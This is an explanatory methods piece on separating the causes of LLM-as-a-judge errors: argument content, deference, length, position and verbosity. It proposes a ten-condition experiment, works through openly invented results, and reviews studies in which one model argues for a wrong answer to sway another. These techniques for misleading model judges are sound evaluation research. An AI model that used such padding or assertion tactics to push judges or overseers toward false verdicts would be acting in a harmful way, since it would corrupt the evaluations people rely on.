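It is hard to tell from a single case which cause misled the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests three reasons why debate among models made their judgments less robust: persuasive but false arguments, anchoring on an early point, and redundant text. It supports them with selected cases, but one case can fit all three, just as the invented debate about the hottest planet fits several explanations. Researchers can separate the causes by having judges answer the same set of questions with many versions of the transcript.

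### Ten conditions on one set of questions

The experimenter starts with known questions, which the judge has answered correctly five times out of five with the options shuffled. For each question, the experimenter chooses one wrong option to promote and uses it in every condition. Before the judging starts, one writer produces two 100-word arguments, one for the wrong option and one for the correct answer, and these stay the same throughout. Filler brings the longer transcripts to 600 words.

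A model judge then answers every question under all ten conditions, each time in a new session. People would remember a question, so after the screening each person should see it in only one condition. For the question of whether Mercury or Venus is hotter, the conditions are:

- **Ask again:** the question with no added text.
- **Filler:** 600 words about craters and spacecraft that favour neither planet.
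- **Assertion:** "The answer is Mercury."
- **Repeated assertion:** the same sentence over and over, up to 600 words.
- **Borrowed argument:** the assertion followed by an argument about a different question, 100 words in all.
- **Short argument:** the assertion followed by the argument about sunlight, also 100 words.
- **Padded argument:** the short argument plus 500 words of filler.
- **Equal debate:** the arguments for Mercury and Venus, each padded to 300 words.
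- **Longer wrong side:** the same debate with Mercury's speech padded to 450 words and Venus's to 150.
- **Longer right side:** the same debate with those lengths reversed.

Each debate runs in both speaking orders. The table shows how each cause would change the number of wrong answers if it acted alone. A plus sign means more, a minus sign means fewer, and 0 means no change.

| Condition | Argument content | Deference | Length effect | Position bias | Verbosity bias |
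|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Assertion | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated assertion | 0 | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Borrowed argument | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short argument | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded argument | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Equal debate | + if the reply is weak | 0 | + | + or −, by order | 0 |
| Longer wrong side | + if the reply is weak | 0 | + | + or −, by order | + |
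| Longer right side | + if the reply is weak | 0 | + | + or −, by order | − |

Deference should have no effect in the debates because the transcript states both answers. This assumes the judge has no reason to trust one speaker more than the other.

### What each comparison isolates

Comparing "assertion" with "ask again" measures deference, since the assertion adds only an answer without reasons. Comparing the short argument with the borrowed one measures the effect of argument content. Both are 100 words long and state the wrong answer, but only the short argument gives reasons that bear on the question. A borrowed argument can also make a judge suspicious, as the mismatched explanations did in the experiment by Cai and colleagues, and suspicion would exaggerate the difference. A real effect of content should therefore also appear between the short argument and the bare assertion.

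Testing the effect of length takes two comparisons. Comparing "filler" with "ask again" shows whether extra text alone makes the judge change a correct answer to a wrong one. Comparing the padded argument with the short one shows what effect filler has when the judge also reads a wrong argument.

Repetition is harder to isolate, because repeating a sentence also lengthens the transcript. The experimenter can subtract the effect of length:

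(repeated assertion − assertion) − (filler − ask again).

An eleventh condition, with a single assertion inside 600 words of filler, would be a more direct comparison.

To measure position bias, the experimenter compares two versions of the same debate that differ only in who speaks first. To measure verbosity bias, the experimenter compares a version in which filler makes the wrong side longer with one in which the same filler makes the right side longer. The arguments and total length are the same in both.

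Comparing the padded argument with the equal debate measures the value of a reply. Both are 600 words long and contain the same case for Mercury, but the debate replaces 100 words of filler with an argument for Venus.

### Working through a set of results

Suppose a model judge answers 400 known questions in each condition. These invented results show how often it is wrong when there is no opposing adviser:

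| Condition | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Ask again | 2% |
| Filler | 2% |
| Assertion | 8% |
| Repeated assertion | 9% |
| Borrowed argument | 7% |
| Short argument | 20% |
| Padded argument | 32% |

The short argument produced errors on 20% of questions. Two of those percentage points come from re-asking alone, six from the stated answer (8 − 2), and twelve from the reasons (20 − 8). The borrowed argument did no more harm than the bare assertion, so the reasons caused errors because they addressed the question. Repetition made no clear difference, since the one-point gap is well within the margin of error for 400 questions.

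Padding raises the rate by another twelve points, to 32%. The same kind of filler had no effect by itself, so 600 words of it did not make this judge forget the answer or lose track of the question. The filler seems to have made a wrong argument harder to resist, perhaps by leaving the judge less able to think of objections.

The debates give these error rates:

| Debate | Wrong side speaks first | Wrong side speaks second |
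|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 12% | 6% |
| Longer wrong side | 18% | 10% |
| Longer right side | 8% | 4% |

When the lengths are equal, the judge is wrong 9% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the padded argument alone. The reply prevents about 23 errors per 100 questions, more than any other change in the experiment.

The 18% cell most closely matches the invented debate, where the Mercury adviser spoke first and wrote more. Equalising the lengths lowers the rate from 18% to 12%. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders removes the position bias and lowers the rate further, to 8.5%. Of that 8.5%, 2 points are the re-asking rate, and the other 6.5 are whatever effect the wrong side's case had despite the reply.

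Each cause's share depends somewhat on the order of subtraction. In this sequence, length accounts for 6 points and position for 3.5. Removing the position bias first would give 5 points to length and 4.5 to position. Reporting both splits is more honest than choosing one.

### Causes that act together

A regression can estimate all of these effects at once and test whether one changes the strength of another. For the conditions without an opponent, let *S* = 1 if the transcript states the wrong answer, *A* = 1 if it gives a relevant argument for it, *R* = 1 if it repeats the assertion, and *L* = 1 if it is 600 words long. Each variable is otherwise zero. The judge's log-odds of a wrong answer on question *q* are

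β₀ + β_S*S* + β_A*A* + β_R*R* + β_L*L* + β_AL(*A* × *L*) + *u*_q.

The last term, *u*_q, allows some questions to be harder than others in every condition. The interaction term, β_AL, measures how much more harm the filler does when there is also a wrong argument.

In the invented results, stating the answer multiplies the odds of an error by about 4.3, and adding the argument multiplies them by another 2.9. Filler alone leaves the odds unchanged, but with the argument present it multiplies them by 1.9. β_AL is therefore about 0.63, the natural logarithm of 1.9.

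An interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. Suppose filler had instead raised errors from 2% to 4% by itself and from 20% to 34% when added to the argument. The second increase is seven times as large in percentage points. But the odds of an error would have roughly doubled in both cases, so β_AL would be close to zero. Percentage points show how many errors a shorter transcript would prevent, while log-odds are better for testing whether filler weakens the judge's preference by a constant amount.

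Rare errors also make the interaction hard to estimate. With 400 questions, each of the two control conditions produces only eight errors. If the conditions are statistically independent, the 95% interval for β_AL runs from about −0.4 to 1.7, which includes zero. In percentage points, the interaction is 12, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18. Asking a model judge each control question many times would be inexpensive and would reduce the uncertainty.

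For the debates, the regression can use signed variables, as Liu and colleagues did to record which side they had manipulated. Let *O* be +1 when the wrong side speaks first and −1 when it speaks second, and let *D* be the wrong side's lead in hundreds of words. In the example, the coefficients of *O* and *D* are about 0.36 and 0.16. Speaking first rather than second therefore changes the log-odds by about 0.72, the same effect as a lead of about 450 words.

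### How many questions the experiment needs

Because the judge answers the same questions in every condition, only the questions on which two conditions disagree help to compare them. Suppose 8% of questions fail only with the padded argument and 3% fail only with the short one. With *p*₁ = 0.08 and *p*₂ = 0.03, McNemar's test needs approximately

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₁ + *p*₂) + 0.84√(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

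questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The numerator is about 0.857 and the denominator is 0.0025, so *n* is about 343. The experimenter can expect some 27 questions to fail only with the padded argument and 10 to fail only with the short one.

Smaller differences need far more questions. If the shares were 6% and 4%, *n* would be about 1,960. Testing five comparisons instead of one also takes more questions. A simple correction sets the threshold for each at 1%, which raises *n* from 343 to about 510.

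Related questions provide less information than independent ones. With *m* questions per topic and a correlation of ρ between results within a topic, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Carro and colleagues found that single judges' results on the same topic were almost uncorrelated, with ρ at most 0.04. Even so, with ten questions per topic, a ρ of 0.04 would raise the required number from 343 to about 470.

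All these numbers refer to questions that have passed the screening. If the judge knows the answers to half of the candidate questions, the experimenter needs to write twice as many.

### Experiments that cover part of the design

The closest existing experiment is in *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on MMLU questions they had initially answered correctly. In one part, Tencent's Hunyuan-7B argued for a wrong option and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B answered after reading the argument. Before arguing, Hunyuan wrote out its reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens. The researchers gave Qwen the argument with this reasoning, without it, or with other text in its place.

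| Text accompanying the wrong argument | Wrong option adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Blank padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| Conclusion repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Conclusion stated once, surrounded by padding | 73–74% |
| Reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same question | 32.4% |

Blank padding raised the rate by 16 points, and stating the conclusion once within it added about 11 more. Repeating the conclusion up to ten times at the same total length changed the rate by less than 2 points. Hunyuan's reasoning was only 3.5 points more effective than padding. So for this judge, length and one more statement of the answer mattered much more than additional reasons.

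Zhao and colleagues call this a length bias, but their experiment does not show what kind. Every version included the wrong argument, so they did not test padding alone. The padding may have disrupted the judge's recall, made the argument harder to resist or made the speech look more substantial. Confusion alone is an unlikely explanation, because a confused judge would have spread its errors over all three wrong options, and these figures count only choices of the option that Hunyuan promoted.

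The right answer was also always option A, and the promoted answer was always option D. When the researchers reversed the letters in a separate test, the differences between models remained but the rates changed. Gemini's reasoning may have lowered the rate because it contradicted Hunyuan's argument, so using Gemini's reasoning is not a substitute for using an argument borrowed from another question.

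Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested the effect of neutral filler, which Zhao and colleagues did not. They used 920 questions about pictures that their 11 models had all answered correctly. After one misleading message, the models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 52%. When neutral paragraphs of similar length replaced the misleading ones, accuracy stayed close to 100% through four rounds. Length alone, at least up to a few paragraphs, therefore did little damage to answers the models knew.

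The same experiment shows that the cause of one judge's errors may not explain another's. Some messages only insisted on the wrong answer, while others argued for it by misdescribing the picture. GPT-4o kept 26% of its right answers when the message only insisted and 80% when it argued. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 59% when the message only insisted and 11% when it argued. The averages over all models, 51% and 44%, do not show these opposite patterns. The messages also differed in length and wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding an argument.

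In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether computer programs were correct, then saw each other's verdicts and reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. In controls on a matched set of programs, only asking the judges to look again reproduced 80% of the rise, and showing them the others' verdicts without reasons reproduced 91.5%. Adding the reasoning raised unanimity by 4.3 percentage points over verdicts alone. These figures measure agreement, not harmful flips, and Shu notes that the design does not separate persuasion from context length.

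The experiments by Hao et al. and Cai et al. also cover some of the conditions. The table compares the four studies closest to the full design.

| Condition | Zhao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | No | No | No | Yes |
| Filler alone | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Wrong answer without reasons | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
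| Repeated assertion, no argument | No | Partly | No | No |
| Argument from another question | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong argument with filler | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Debate in both orders | No | No | No | No |
| Controls run on questions the judge knows | Yes | Yes | No | No |

"Partly" means a near match, such as Cai and colleagues' empty explanations or Zhang and colleagues' filler. The filler came in later rounds, after the misleading paragraph, rather than beside it.

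Debate experiments have swapped speaking orders, and Liu and colleagues lengthened one side, but these studies did not run the single-adviser conditions on the same questions. The most important untested combination is filler alone, a wrong argument alone, and both together on known questions. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a long transcript harms the judge directly or makes bad arguments harder to resist. An argument borrowed from another question and a debate in which only the filler moves between speakers also remain untested on known questions. None of these studies ran this set of conditions with human judges.

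### Confounds in the texts and the questions

An experimenter could also test length by summarising long transcripts, but a summary may also omit the misleading step, state it more clearly or drop the reply. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that asking for different persuasive styles produces texts of very different lengths, and that instructions to write less can make a text less persuasive. So if judges make fewer errors after reading a summary, the cause could be a weaker argument.

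The ten conditions avoid this by adding filler to a fixed argument instead of cutting a long one. But they test the effect of irrelevant words, and real long speeches mostly contain further claims. To study real speeches, the experimenter could delete whole sentences without rewriting the rest, ask independent readers to list the claims in both versions, and keep only the pairs whose lists match.

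Filler may make an adviser look evasive, for example if they answer a question about temperature with four paragraphs on craters. A suspicious judge would make fewer errors, which could cancel out a real length effect. Placing the filler in a neutral background note, outside the speeches, would reduce this risk. This does not work for tests of verbosity bias, because the extra words have to belong to one speaker. In those tests, the experimenter could use several kinds of padding and trust only the results that hold for all of them.

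Adding a debate round does not isolate the effect of transcript length, because it also changes the content. *MADRAG* (2026), a system in which two models debate an essay's score before a third assigns it, became much less accurate after a second round. Its developers suspect verbosity, drift and contradictions, but a second round can introduce all three, so the result does not separate them. Elasky and colleagues found almost no effect when they removed the rebuttals from their debates. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94–99% of problems. A better test would compare an added round with the same number of words of filler.

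Restricting the experiment to known questions makes harmful flips easy to identify, but the results apply only to those questions. Judges also need help with questions they half know. To cover these, the experimenter can include questions the judge answered correctly three or four times out of five and report the results for each group separately. The choice of wrong option also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues promoted the one their models had found most plausible, which probably produced more errors than a random choice would have.

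Missing answers can also distort the comparison. In Shu's experiment, some judges gave no readable verdict on certain programs, which Shu then dropped. After the first round, 31% of the dropped programs had originally split the panel four to three, compared with 4% of those that remained. Comparing all the programs before the discussion with only the remaining ones afterwards would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. Unreadable answers should count as a separate outcome, and every comparison should use the same questions.

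### Reading time, recall and edited reasoning

A judge's stated reasons for its verdict may not be the real ones. Measurements taken while it reads and decides can help check them.

For human judges, the simplest test is to measure reading time. If judges go wrong because they overlook the reply, they should make more errors when they spend little time on it. If the wrong argument persuades them, they may have read the reply as carefully as everyone else. Slow reading is ambiguous because it can mean either care or confusion. Comparing each judge's reading time with their own usual speed helps.

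Liu and colleagues made participants wait a minimum time before leaving each turn of the debate. They excluded 31 of 400 people for reading faster than 400 words per minute or failing a question about the story. These precautions make sense in a study of rhetoric, but a study of transcript length should keep such readers because they are the most likely to have missed something.

Recall questions can help show whether a judge missed a reply or rejected it. After the verdict, the experimenter asks what reason the Venus adviser gave. A judge that chose Mercury but remembers the point about the atmosphere must have discounted it. A judge that cannot remember the point may have missed it or read it and forgotten. Asking before the verdict would reduce forgetting but also draw attention to the reply, so the experimenter should ask only a random half of the judges and check whether the question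 changes their verdicts.

The equivalent test for model judges is to ask them to quote the decisive sentence word for word. If a judge fails, that suggests it could not find the sentence in the transcript. A correct quotation is less informative, because the models in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* could copy out a problem perfectly and still answer it wrongly.

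Written explanations can suggest what to test next. Liu and colleagues found that participants who focused on physical evidence chose the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Looking for physical evidence may have helped them, or some stories may have had clearer evidence to mention. Telling a random half of the judges to look for physical evidence would distinguish between these possibilities.

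Experimenters can also edit a model judge's reasoning to test whether a particular step led to an error. Suppose a judge, asked which planet is hottest, writes that Mercury receives more sunlight than Venus and then wrongly chooses Mercury. The experimenter stops the judge before the verdict, deletes that sentence and lets it continue. If the judge now chooses Venus, the sentence probably contributed to the error. If it still chooses Mercury, it may have settled on the answer earlier or may have rebuilt the argument. As a control, the experimenter deletes an unimportant sentence of the same length to see how often any edit changes the verdict.

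Zhao and colleagues intervened inside Qwen2.5-7B, hiding the key words of an argument's conclusion while leaving the reasons visible. The model no longer adopted the wrong answer. In its final layer, each token of the conclusion had received about 20 times as much attention as each token of the explanation. Both results are consistent with deference to a stated answer. But the researchers caution that attention does not establish a cause, and hiding the conclusion can also remove the label of the option the argument supports. A judge persuaded by the reasons might then not know which option to choose.
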